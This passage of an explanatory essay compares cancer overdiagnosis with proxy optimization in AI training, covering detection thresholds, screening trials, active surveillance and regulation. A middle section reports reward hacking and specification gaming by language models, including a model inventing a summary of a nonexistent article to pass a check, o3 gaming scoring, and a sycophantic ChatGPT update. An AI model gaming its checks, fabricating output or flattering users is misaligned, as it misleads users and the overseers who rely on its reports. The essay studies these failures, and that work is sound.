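A simple model shows how more detection can help at first and later do harm. Suppose a lesion has a probability *p* of being one whose treatment prevents a death, which is worth *b*. Treating any other lesion costs *h*. These other lesions include overdiagnosed tumours, but also tumours that doctors could have cured later and tumours that kill despite early treatment. The expected gain from finding and treating one more lesion is:

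*pb* − (1 − *p*)*h*

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *h* ÷ (*b* + *h*). If preventing a death counts as 20 units of benefit and a needless treatment as 1 unit of harm, the threshold is 1 ÷ 21, or about 4.8%.

In a hypothetical example, a clinic can run its scanner at five settings. Each setting after the first finds all the lesions the previous one found plus 100 more, and fewer of each new 100 are worth treating.

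| Setting | Lesions found in total | Worth treating among the latest 100 | Net benefit of the latest 100 | Total net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 | +740 | 740 |
| 2 | 200 | 20 | +320 | 1,060 |
| 3 | 300 | 8 | +68 | 1,128 |
| 4 | 400 | 3 | −37 | 1,091 |
| 5 | 500 | 1 | −79 | 1,012 |

The number of detections rises steadily to 500, but net benefit peaks at 300 detections. At the fourth setting, only 3% of the additional lesions are worth treating, which is below the threshold, so the extra harm exceeds the extra benefit. The clinic still prevents more deaths at each setting, from 40 at the first to 72 at the fifth.

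A screening programme can do a lot of good overall and still be too sensitive. At the fifth setting, 14% of all lesions found are worth treating, about three times the 4.8% threshold, even though finding the last 200 made patients worse off on balance. The English breast screening studies imply that screening prevents roughly one death for every eight cancers it detects. That is also well above the threshold, but an average can't show whether the latest increase in sensitivity was worthwhile.

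The relevant cancers for judging AI in mammography are the additional ones it helps detect. Radiologists in the Swedish MASAI trial found 76 more cancers with AI than without it. If one prevented death is worth 20 needless treatments, early treatment would have to prevent at least four deaths among those 76 women for the benefit of the extra detection to outweigh the harm, and nobody knows yet whether it will.

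The peak also depends on how much harm each needless treatment does. The next table keeps *b* at 20 and changes only *h*.

| Cost of a needless treatment (*h*) | Threshold for *p* | Best setting | Net benefit there | Net benefit at setting 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 5 | 1,397 | 1,397 |
| 0.5 | 2.4% | 4 | 1,256 | 1,226 |
| 1 | 4.8% | 3 | 1,128 | 1,012 |
| 4 | 16.7% | 2 | 640 | −272 |
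| 8 | 28.6% | 1 | 320 | −1,984 |

The most sensitive setting is best when treatment is almost harmless, but the clinic should stop at the first setting when treatment is harsh. Running the scanner at the fifth would then be much worse than not scanning anyone. This gives some support to dermatologists who see little harm in removing a suspicious mole, because losing a mole usually harms a patient much less than losing a thyroid.

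The same calculation applies to Korea, where doctors diagnosed about 28,000 more thyroid cancers in 2012 than in 2006. With *b* at 20 and *h* at 1, the additional diagnoses would have done more good than harm only if they prevented more than 1,300 deaths, yet thyroid cancer killed 322 people in 2006 and 358 in 2012. If preventing one death counts as much as 200 needless treatments, the break-even point drops to about 140 deaths. National mortality figures can't rule out a benefit of that size as easily, especially since some of the prevented deaths would have occurred many years later. People who agree on the data can therefore still disagree about the screening if they weigh an operation against a death differently.

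The model leaves out false positives, and including them would move the peak towards less searching. If each setting also added false alarms with a total harm of 100, the third setting would produce a loss of 32 instead of a gain of 68, and the second would be best. The model also gives every prevented death the same value, although a woman of 50 usually has more years to gain than a woman of 80. The biggest practical difficulty is *p*, which researchers can only estimate for groups of patients, often with wide uncertainty.

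### Reward models and the same curve

Companies that train chatbots have a similar problem, because no formula measures how good an answer is. They often have people compare pairs of answers, then train a second system, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the chatbot further to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The score is the proxy, and the target is an answer that people would judge to be good.

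Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when training pushes this score too far. Because collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, they had a large reward model choose the better answer in 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models on most of those choices. They optimized a language model against one of the smaller reward models and used the large one to check whether the answers were improving. The smaller model's score, the proxy, kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

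The researchers found formulas that fit these curves. They measured how far the optimized model's answers had moved from the original model's, using the square root of a standard statistical measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If this distance is *d*, the true score *R* under the simplest method of optimization is:

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here α sets how fast the answers improve at first, and β sets how strongly further optimization lowers the true score. The true score peaks at *d* = α ÷ 2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The formula describes a method called best-of-*n*, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000.

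For reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself in small steps, the formula is *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*). The true score again rises and then falls, but over a longer distance. Larger reward models and more training comparisons reduced the problem but did not remove it.

Later theoretical work still builds on these experiments, although they used models from the GPT-3 family, which are now several generations old. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as the range in which raising the proxy reward lowers the true reward. By this definition, the clinic in the invented example overoptimizes only at the fourth and fifth settings. At the second and third settings, it still gains, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

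Gao and colleagues also used Manheim and Garrabrant's categories to explain the curve. Under standard assumptions about random error, the true score would have kept rising, though more slowly than the proxy, so they attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training examples, the reward model learns to score length highly, and optimization then produces answers far longer than anyone wants. Doctors made a comparable mistake when they applied what they knew about symptomatic cancers to tiny ones.

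More recent training often relies on rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight situations in which a model could score well without doing the task as intended. In one, the model had to complete a set of tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty. The scoring program checked only that each answer was present and in the right format, so a model could pass by inventing a summary of an article that did not exist.

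All the models exploited the scoring at least sometimes in most of the eight situations. In each of four pairs of models, the one given additional reinforcement learning for reasoning exploited the scoring 32% to 170% more often than the other. Telling models not to exploit the scoring reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it. In a small test of newer coding models, Gui (*Coding or Cheating?*, 2026) found that nearly all of them tried to obtain answers instead of working them out, mostly on the hardest tasks.

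Mathematicians have raised a similar concern about mathematics, now that AI can solve major open problems. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 Fields Medal winners, which argues that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) explains that proofs lose value as a proxy when a machine can produce them without that understanding. Similarly, a cancer diagnosis used to be a reliable sign of danger because doctors seldom found small, harmless tumours.

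Mathematicians do not all agree on the target, however. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, objects that some mathematicians care most about solving problems and value understanding because it helps them do so. The aim of cancer screening, a longer and better life, is much less disputed. Still, most people in the British survey of attitudes to screening wanted to be tested even for harmless cancers, so some may value a diagnosis for its own sake.

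### What cancer screening and AI training have in common

In both fields, harm can go unnoticed because nobody observes the target directly. Gao and colleagues could plot the fall in true score only because they had a second model that could score every answer immediately. Screening programmes have no equivalent, so when a surgeon removes a harmless tumour, the doctor and the patient both see a successful treatment.

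Human judgments can also be wrong in ways that training then reinforces. Gao and colleagues note that people may prefer answers that only appear to be what they want, and cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball. A reward model that predicted those judgments perfectly would still reward the wrong behaviour. Similarly, a cancer detector that perfectly matched pathologists' verdicts would reproduce any errors in them.

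Another similarity is that the usual checks often share the proxy's error. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that made it flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. The company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably contributed because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

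Before the release, OpenAI tried the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on the same kind of ratings, so it was badly suited to revealing that the ratings were misleading. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because the other results were good. Five-year survival and sensitivity have a similar weakness as checks on cancer screening, because both improve when doctors find more harmless tumours.

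People noticed the problem much sooner with OpenAI's update than with thyroid screening in Korea. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days, because users could see the flattery in their own conversations. Korea's thyroid diagnoses rose for more than a decade before the public campaign against screening, because the problem was visible only in population statistics.

### Where the analogy breaks down

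Doctors know how screening programmes count success, but there is no evidence that they looked for harmless tumours to improve their figures. Most were trying to avoid missing a dangerous cancer. By contrast, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 model gamed the scoring in every run of one research task. Such behaviour was more than 43 times as common in tasks where the model could see the whole scoring function as in another set of tasks, although the two sets also differed in other ways.

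This objection is strong against comparing overdiagnosis with an AI model that exploits a test, but weaker against comparing it with the reward models Gao and colleagues studied in 2022. They did not think their models were capable of deliberately manipulating the reward, yet the true score still fell. A proxy can therefore fail without deliberate manipulation, and the cancer cases are much closer to this kind of failure.

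Overdiagnosis also differs from reinforcement learning in how the proxy is pushed up. Each step of reinforcement learning pushes the model towards a higher score, whereas Korea had no central programme to raise the number of thyroid cancers diagnosed. The count rose because many clinics, doctors and patients made separate decisions, and it fell by almost half within three years when enough of them changed their minds. AI detectors are explicitly optimized, but for agreement with doctors rather than for the number of cancers found.

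Another difference is that an overdiagnosis is a correct finding, and most of the physical harm comes later, from surgery, drugs or radiation. When a model invents a summary to get a high score, the summary itself is the failure, and in the reward-model experiments the answers got worse. In the clinic example, the net benefit falls only because *h* is greater than zero. If needless treatment did no harm, the total would rise from 800 at the first setting to 1,440 at the fifth, with smaller gains each time.

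Medicine can therefore reduce the harm by treating low-risk cancers less aggressively, even if it finds just as many. This remedy has no obvious counterpart in the reward-model experiments. It would not remove all the harm, because some of it comes from the diagnosis itself.

Breast cancer screening is the clearest case of a proxy keeping much of its value after becoming a target. In most of the trials, women invited to mammography were less likely to die of breast cancer, so finding more cancers brought the programmes closer to their goal, even though some of the additional cancers were overdiagnosed. These results are evidence against applying the popular version of Goodhart's law too broadly. In that version, which Gao and colleagues quote, a measure "ceases to be a good measure" once it becomes a target.

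Goodhart's law gives a reason to expect that the benefit of looking harder for cancer will shrink and may eventually turn into net harm, but it can't be used to predict when. Thyroid screening in Korea probably went well past the point of net harm. The trials and the English studies suggest that standard mammography has not reached that point for most women of screening age. Whether AI-supported mammogram reading has reached it depends on how many of the additional cancers it finds would have caused harm.

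## Ways to tie detection back to outcomes

Doctors and health services can reduce overdiagnosis, or the harm it causes, by testing fewer people, biopsying fewer of the lesions they see, giving low-risk lesions a less alarming name, or monitoring them instead of operating. Health services can also demand better evidence before they adopt new detection tools, including AI.

### Looking less

The simplest remedy is not to screen adults without symptoms, and in 2017 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended against doing so for thyroid cancer. In *Recent Changes in the Incidence of Thyroid Cancer in Korea*, Choi, Lee and colleagues link this position and stricter clinical guidelines to falling diagnoses in many regions. The timing only partly fits in the US, where incidence began falling by about 2.8% a year after 2014, well before the recommendation. Earlier guidelines on which nodules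 to biopsy are more likely to have started that decline.

Diagnoses in Korea fell by almost half in three years, but the decline was uneven. The rate among people in their thirties fell from 105 per 100,000 in 2012 to 66 in 2015, but the rate among people under 30 did not fall by a statistically significant amount. Choi and colleagues cannot rule out a true increase in the disease, and advice against screening would not affect such an increase.

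Such advice also does not help a patient whose nodule appears on a neck scan done for another reason. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Thyroid Cancer*, report that ultrasound reveals nodules in 20% to 67% of people and that about 90% of nodules are benign. Doctors therefore generally reserve needle biopsies for suspicious nodules of at least 1 cm. As a result, a small but aggressive cancer may go undiagnosed until it grows. Korean registry data suggest this is rare, because cancers with distant spread became less common after doctors cut back.

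Some other features that doctors score may be less reliable than size. Li and colleagues cite recent data suggesting that a taller-than-wide shape, which counts heavily in the American scoring system, may not independently predict cancer.

### Matching screening to risk

WISDOM, an American trial, tested whether women could safely have mammograms at intervals matched to their risk instead of every year. Esserman, Fiscalini and colleagues, in *Risk-Based vs Annual Breast Cancer Screening*, randomly assigned 28,372 women aged 40 to 74 to one of the two approaches and followed them for a median of 5.1 years. They placed each woman in the risk-based group in one of four categories, based on genetic tests, breast density and other risk factors. The last two columns give yearly rates per 100,000 women.

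| Risk category | Share of women | Recommended screening | Invasive cancers | Biopsies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 2% | Mammogram and MRI in turn, every six months | 1,279 | 6,647 |
| Elevated | 8% | Mammogram every year | 428 | 3,207 |
| Average | 63% | Mammogram every two years from age 50 | 233 | 1,173 |
| Lowest | 27% | None until age 50 or until risk rises | 169 | 981 |

Doctors diagnosed invasive cancer more than seven times as often in the highest category as in the lowest. Some of that gap may come from the screening, since scanning women every six months gives doctors more chances to find a cancer.

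The main safety measure was the rate of cancers at stage IIB or worse, roughly those over 5 cm, or over 2 cm with spread to lymph nodes. The risk-based group had 21 of these cancers and the annual group had 31, or 30 and 48 per 100,000 women a year. The risk-based rate was 18 lower, with an uncertainty range from 40 lower to 4 higher. The researchers would have accepted a rate up to 50 higher, which would have doubled the annual group's rate, so risk-based screening easily met a lenient standard, but the trial did not show that it was better. Fernandez (2025) nevertheless writes in *UCSF Study Finds a Better Way to Screen for Breast Cancer*, an article from the university that coordinated the trial, that the approach "can lower the chance of more advanced cancers".

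The trial's other main aim was to reduce biopsies, which Esserman and colleagues call "a proxy for morbidity". Risk-based screening did not achieve this, with 1,029 biopsies in the risk-based group and 943 in the annual group. The number of cancers diagnosed, including DCIS, was nearly equal, at 260 in the risk-based group and 263 in the annual group, so there is no sign that risk-based screening reduced overdiagnosis.

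However, WISDOM was a weak test of screening less, because the two groups had mammograms at similar rates. For every 100 women, researchers recorded about 43 mammograms a year in the risk-based group and 47 in the group assigned to annual screening. Some mammograms may be missing from these records, but many women clearly didn't follow their assigned schedule, and in later years only 20% to 30% did. Women assigned to fewer scans often had extra ones, and the risk-based group had about 50% more MRI scans. MyPeBS, a similar European trial, is due to report in 2027.

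### Giving low-risk lesions another name

Some doctors want to stop calling the least dangerous lesions cancer, because the word makes patients and surgeons more likely to choose treatment. In 2016, an international panel led by the pathologist Yuri Nikiforov reviewed a type of thyroid tumour whose cells resembled papillary carcinoma but had not broken out of the surrounding capsule. None of 109 patients with these tumours had any sign of disease after at least ten years. The panel dropped "carcinoma" from the tumour's name and called it "noninvasive follicular thyroid neoplasm with papillary-like nuclear features", or NIFTP.

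The new name can spare patients further surgery, radioactive iodine and the belief that they have had cancer. They still need the first operation, because a pathologist must examine the whole capsule to rule out invasion. The change also lowers the recorded incidence of thyroid cancer without changing the tumours people have, so comparisons of rates before and after 2016 have to account for it.

Similar proposals exist for other organs. In 2013, Laura Esserman, who later led WISDOM, and two colleagues proposed that doctors stop using the word cancer for DCIS and similar conditions. The pathologist David Elder suggested a name for the lowest-risk thin melanomas that also leaves out the word melanoma.

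Critics worry that a gentler name could hide real danger, and for DCIS their concern is reasonable. In LORD, a Dutch trial of monitoring DCIS, surgeons found invasive cancer in 29 of 363 women thought to have only low-risk DCIS. Pathologists examine a whole thyroid tumour before they call it NIFTP, but they would have to rename DCIS from a needle sample.

Patients may already underestimate the risk. *DCIS knowledge of women choosing between active surveillance and surgery* tested 376 LORD participants who had received information about their diagnosis and options. Two-thirds answered at most three of seven questions correctly, and many of the errors involved overestimating the safety of monitoring. A softer name could worsen that misunderstanding, but it might also reduce the fear that leads some women to have more surgery than they need.

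### Monitoring small thyroid cancers

Active surveillance means monitoring a low-risk cancer and treating it only if it progresses. Akira Miyauchi of Kuma Hospital in Kobe, Japan, proposed it for small thyroid cancers in 1993. He expected most of them to stay small and thought operating on all of them would do more harm than good.

*Long-Term Outcomes of Active Surveillance and Immediate Surgery for Adult Patients* (Miyauchi, Ito and colleagues, 2023) reports the hospital's results over 30 years. The patients had papillary thyroid cancers of about 1 cm or less with no sign of spread. Doctors monitored 3,222 of them, usually with an ultrasound scan once or twice a year, and operated on another 2,424 within a year of diagnosis. No patient in either group is known to have died of thyroid cancer. Among monitored patients, the tumour grew by at least 3 mm in 4.7% within ten years and in 6.6% within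 20. New lymph node spread appeared in 1.0% and 1.6% over the same periods.

Surgeons eventually operated on 394 of the monitored patients, or 12.2%. Only 94 of these operations were for progression. Another 163 were done because the doctor preferred surgery, 58 because the patient did, and 79 for other reasons, such as a different thyroid disease.

The patients were not assigned at random, and the monitored patients were older and had smaller tumours. The hospital lost contact with 26% of them, many during the pandemic, so it could have missed a few bad outcomes. Patients counted as monitored only if they went at least a year without surgery, which would exclude anyone whose tumour grew quickly and was removed in the first year. That rule cannot have excluded any known deaths, because the surgery group had none either.

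Other hospitals have had broadly similar results, but the share of tumours that progress depends on the definition of progression. In the table, the Korean figures come from *Recent Advances in the Surgical Management of Thyroid Cancer*, the New York figures from *Conservative management of low-risk papillary thyroid carcinoma*, and the Toronto figures from *Long-Term Durability of Active Surveillance of Small, Low-Risk Papillary Thyroid Cancer* (Sawka, Ghai and colleagues, 2025).

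| Place | Tumour size | Patients monitored | Definition of progression | Share that progressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kobe | Up to 10 mm | 3,222 | Growth of at least 3 mm on two scans in a row | 3.8% |
| South Korea | Up to 10 mm | 755 | Growth of over 3 mm in one dimension or 2 mm in two, or new spread | 9.6% |
| New York | Up to 15 mm | 284 | Growth of at least 3 mm | 3.8% |
| Toronto | Under 20 mm | 155 | Growth or suspected spread | 14% |

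In New York, the share rises to 12.7% if progression means a 50% increase in volume. Kuma Hospital's 2014 report on 1,235 patients gave a ten-year growth rate of 8%. The hospital's later figure is lower, probably partly because it now requires growth on two scans in a row.

Many patients stop surveillance although their tumour has not progressed. *Active Surveillance in Early Thyroid Cancer*, a pooled analysis of 14 studies and 7,291 patients, found that 12.7% later had surgery, about a third of them because of progression. In Toronto, 37 of 155 monitored patients switched to treatment or met the criteria for it: 21 because of progression, 15 by choice, and one because scans could not measure the tumour reliably. The five-year rate was 41.5% in patients under 45 and 5.1% in those 65 or older. Nine of the 40 youngest patients chose treatment without progression, compared with none of the 40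 oldest.

Some younger people will not accept the burden of living for decades with an untreated cancer. Surveillance is therefore easiest for older patients, who are also the most likely to die of something else first.

### Monitoring DCIS

DCIS is riskier to monitor. *Outcomes from low-risk ductal carcinoma in situ* cites estimates that about 30% of low- and intermediate-grade DCIS and 60% of high-grade DCIS becomes invasive within 5 to 20 years if untreated. Four trials have tested skipping immediate surgery for low-risk cases. Some details below come from *De-escalation of breast surgery for early stage breast cancer* (Murata, Fujisawa and colleagues, 2026).

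| Trial | Women | Design | Invasive cancer in the same breast |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET, United States | 995 | Random assignment | 4.2% with monitoring, 5.9% with usual care, at two years |
| LORD, Netherlands | 1,423 | Mostly patients' choice | 6% with monitoring, 1% or 9% with surgery, median 23 months |
| LORETTA, Japan | 341 | Tamoxifen without surgery for everyone | 9.8%, estimated at five years |
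| LORIS, United Kingdom | 188 | Random assignment | Main results not yet fully published |

The COMET trial compared monitoring with usual care, which normally means surgery. *Imaging Ductal Carcinoma In Situ in the Era of De-Escalation* reports that monitoring met the trial's standard for being no worse at two years. But many women did not follow their assignment. In the main analysis, only 264 of the 473 women assigned to usual care had surgery, as did 82 of the 484 assigned to monitoring. This made the groups' treatment more alike, which makes it easier to conclude that monitoring is no worse.

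Early results also favour monitoring because surgery reveals invasive cancers that the biopsy missed, and these count immediately, whereas in monitored women such cancers count only when a later test finds them. ESMO's *Active monitoring promising for women with low risk ductal carcinoma in situ* reports that the COMET researchers want longer follow-up before judging whether monitoring stays safe.

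In LORD, this timing problem changes which group looks better. The trial's summary, reproduced in Audio Journal of Oncology's *Jelle Wesseling MD PhD; 2026 EBCC* (2026), lists 4 invasive cancers among 363 women assigned to or choosing standard treatment (1%) and 63 among 1,060 assigned to or choosing monitoring (6%). Adding the 29 cancers that surgeons found at the first operation raises the standard-treatment figure to 33 (9%).

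If hidden invasive cancer was as common among the monitored women as among those who had surgery, about 85 of the monitored women had it from the start. Only 63 cases have been found so far, so all of them could have been present from the start, without any DCIS progressing during the trial. The monitored group's lower rate, 6% against 9%, does not show that monitoring prevents cancer, because some hidden cancers may not have been found yet. The estimate of 85 is rough, since most women chose their own treatment and the groups may have differed.

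Patients most need to know whether the delay makes cancers harder to treat. EORTC's *Early results from a trial of active surveillance for low-risk DCIS* (2026) reports that invasive tumours in monitored women averaged 9 mm, compared with 6 mm in the surgery group, and were no more aggressive. That is encouraging, but two years of follow-up is short for a trial whose main outcome is freedom from invasive cancer at ten years.

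Accounts of why LORD stopped recruiting also differ. The trial's summary says its safety board recommended stopping for futility, meaning the trial was unlikely to achieve its main aim. EORTC's announcement calls the results "reassuring" and says only that the protocol required a stop after 60 invasive cancers. The Audio Journal of Oncology attributes the end of randomisation to reassuring results, but the summary it reproduces says randomisation had proved infeasible. After the first 73 women, the researchers let patients choose, and about three-quarters chose monitoring.

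LORETTA's 9.8% was above the 7% limit its researchers had set in advance, although the uncertainty range of 5.2% to 16.1% includes that limit. Murata and colleagues see the result as a safety concern but note that no woman died of breast cancer. As in LORD, some of the cancers may have been present from the start.

Even if monitoring proves safe, it will help only some overdiagnosed women. *An early economic evaluation of active surveillance for low-risk ductal carcinoma* assumes that half of women with screen-detected DCIS would qualify. DCIS makes up about a fifth of screen-detected breast cancers, so doctors could offer monitoring for roughly one in ten screen-detected cancers, but they would still treat overdiagnosed invasive cancers.

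### A record of what untreated lesions do

Surveillance also produces the records of untreated tumours that AI developers lack. Kuma Hospital has years of scans of tumours that its doctors left in place. Developers could train a system on the earliest scans to predict which tumours would grow.

Only 124 of the 3,222 monitored patients had a tumour that met the hospital's definition of growth, which gives a system few examples to learn from. Another 300 had surgery for reasons other than progression, so nobody knows what their tumours would have done. If developers labelled those tumours harmless, the system would partly learn doctors' and patients' preferences. Developers can reduce this problem by counting each tumour only for the years in which doctors monitored it. It is harder to correct for the selection of low-risk patients for monitoring, so a system trained on these records might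 fail on larger or more suspicious tumours.

For DCIS, researchers would first have to separate invasive cancers that were present at the start from those that developed later. The LORD team is still following all its participants and studying which of them develop invasive cancer.

### Judging AI by what happens to patients

In *Establishing the Evidence Needed for AI-driven Mammography Screening*, Milch and Lee (2025) describe the aims of AI in mammography as better cancer detection, fewer recalls and improved workflow, but a system could achieve all three without preventing any deaths.

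The easiest improvement would be to report low-risk cancers separately. Of the 76 extra cancers in the Swedish MASAI trial, 56 were in situ or grade I invasive cancers. Publishing that breakdown beside the total would make it harder to mistake every extra detection for a benefit, although grade is an imperfect guide to danger.

Trials could also compare how much treatment each group receives. If AI finds dangerous cancers earlier, the AI group should eventually need less chemotherapy and fewer mastectomies. If it mainly finds harmless ones, that group will have more operations without a later drop in either treatment. Researchers would also need to count all diagnoses over several screening rounds and track the rate of late-stage cancer in the population.

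Developers could also choose cut-offs by net benefit instead of by a target sensitivity. In the earlier example, which counted one prevented death as equal to 20 needless treatments, the benefit of treating the additional lesions equalled the harm when 4.8% of them were worth treating.

Active surveillance would change this calculation. Suppose surgery counts as 1 unit of harm, and years of scans and worry count as 0.2. If 12% of monitored patients eventually have surgery, the average harm falls to about 0.32 and the break-even point to 1.6%. Gentler treatment therefore makes more searching worthwhile, provided that early detection still prevents as many deaths. But it could also lead clinics to diagnose far more people, all of whom would need monitoring.

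Deaths are the hardest outcome to measure. Suppose breast cancer would kill 5 of every 1,000 screened women over ten years and AI reduced those deaths by a tenth. By the usual sample-size formula, a trial would need about 300,000 women in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A tenth would be a large effect, since the older trials suggest that mammography as a whole reduces breast cancer deaths by about a fifth.

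Developers can reasonably object that their software will be obsolete before such a trial ends. Not every update should wait a decade, but researchers can test the use of AI in general instead of one version. England's EDITH trial partly does this by assigning different AI systems to different screening centres. With nearly 700,000 women, it might be large enough to study deaths if the researchers combined the two AI groups and the standard group went without AI for years. A health service could also adopt AI provisionally based on interval cancers, then use cancer registries to track late-stage cancers and deaths. It would still need a comparison group to judge whether AI caused any change, which it could create by introducing AI in some regions later than others.

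### What regulators ask for

Regulators generally do not require evidence that detection software prevents deaths. The US Food and Drug Administration clears most mammography software by comparing it with a product already on the market, and developers can support their applications with accuracy tests on stored images. The agency also lets manufacturers get planned updates approved in advance, so a product can change during a long trial without a new review for each update.

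British authorities have tied some uses of AI to further research. In May 2025, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on new technology, conditionally recommended three years' use of Skin Analytics' system for assessing skin lesions while researchers collect more evidence. In breast screening, England is running the EDITH trial before any wider use of AI. Making interval cancers one of the trial's main outcomes would delay the answer by about three years, much less than waiting for deaths would.

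### Which remedies work outside medicine

Some of these remedies would suit other systems that optimize a proxy. AI developers can stop training before performance on the real goal starts to fall, just as a clinic can choose a less sensitive setting. They can also report separately the gains least likely to reflect real improvement, such as coding tests that a model passed by exploiting the scoring. Both steps require a measure of success that training does not optimize and that is good enough to reveal errors in the proxy.

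Active surveillance works for small thyroid cancers because most grow slowly, doctors can measure them, and surgery usually still works later. Waiting is less useful when a chatbot gives someone dangerous advice, because the harm may be immediate.

The closest equivalent is a system that flags possible problems for people to act on. A bank could choose not to act on a random sample of low-value fraud alerts and learn how many led to no loss. Doctors can seldom do this with suspected cancers, and LORD's failed attempt at randomisation shows that it is difficult even when the risk seems low.

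Renaming tumours depends on how patients and doctors react to the word cancer, but renaming a reward would not change what a model learns from it. Size limits for thyroid biopsies rely on the fact that very small thyroid tumours seldom kill. Developers of other systems would need separate evidence that the cases they ignored were equally safe to leave.
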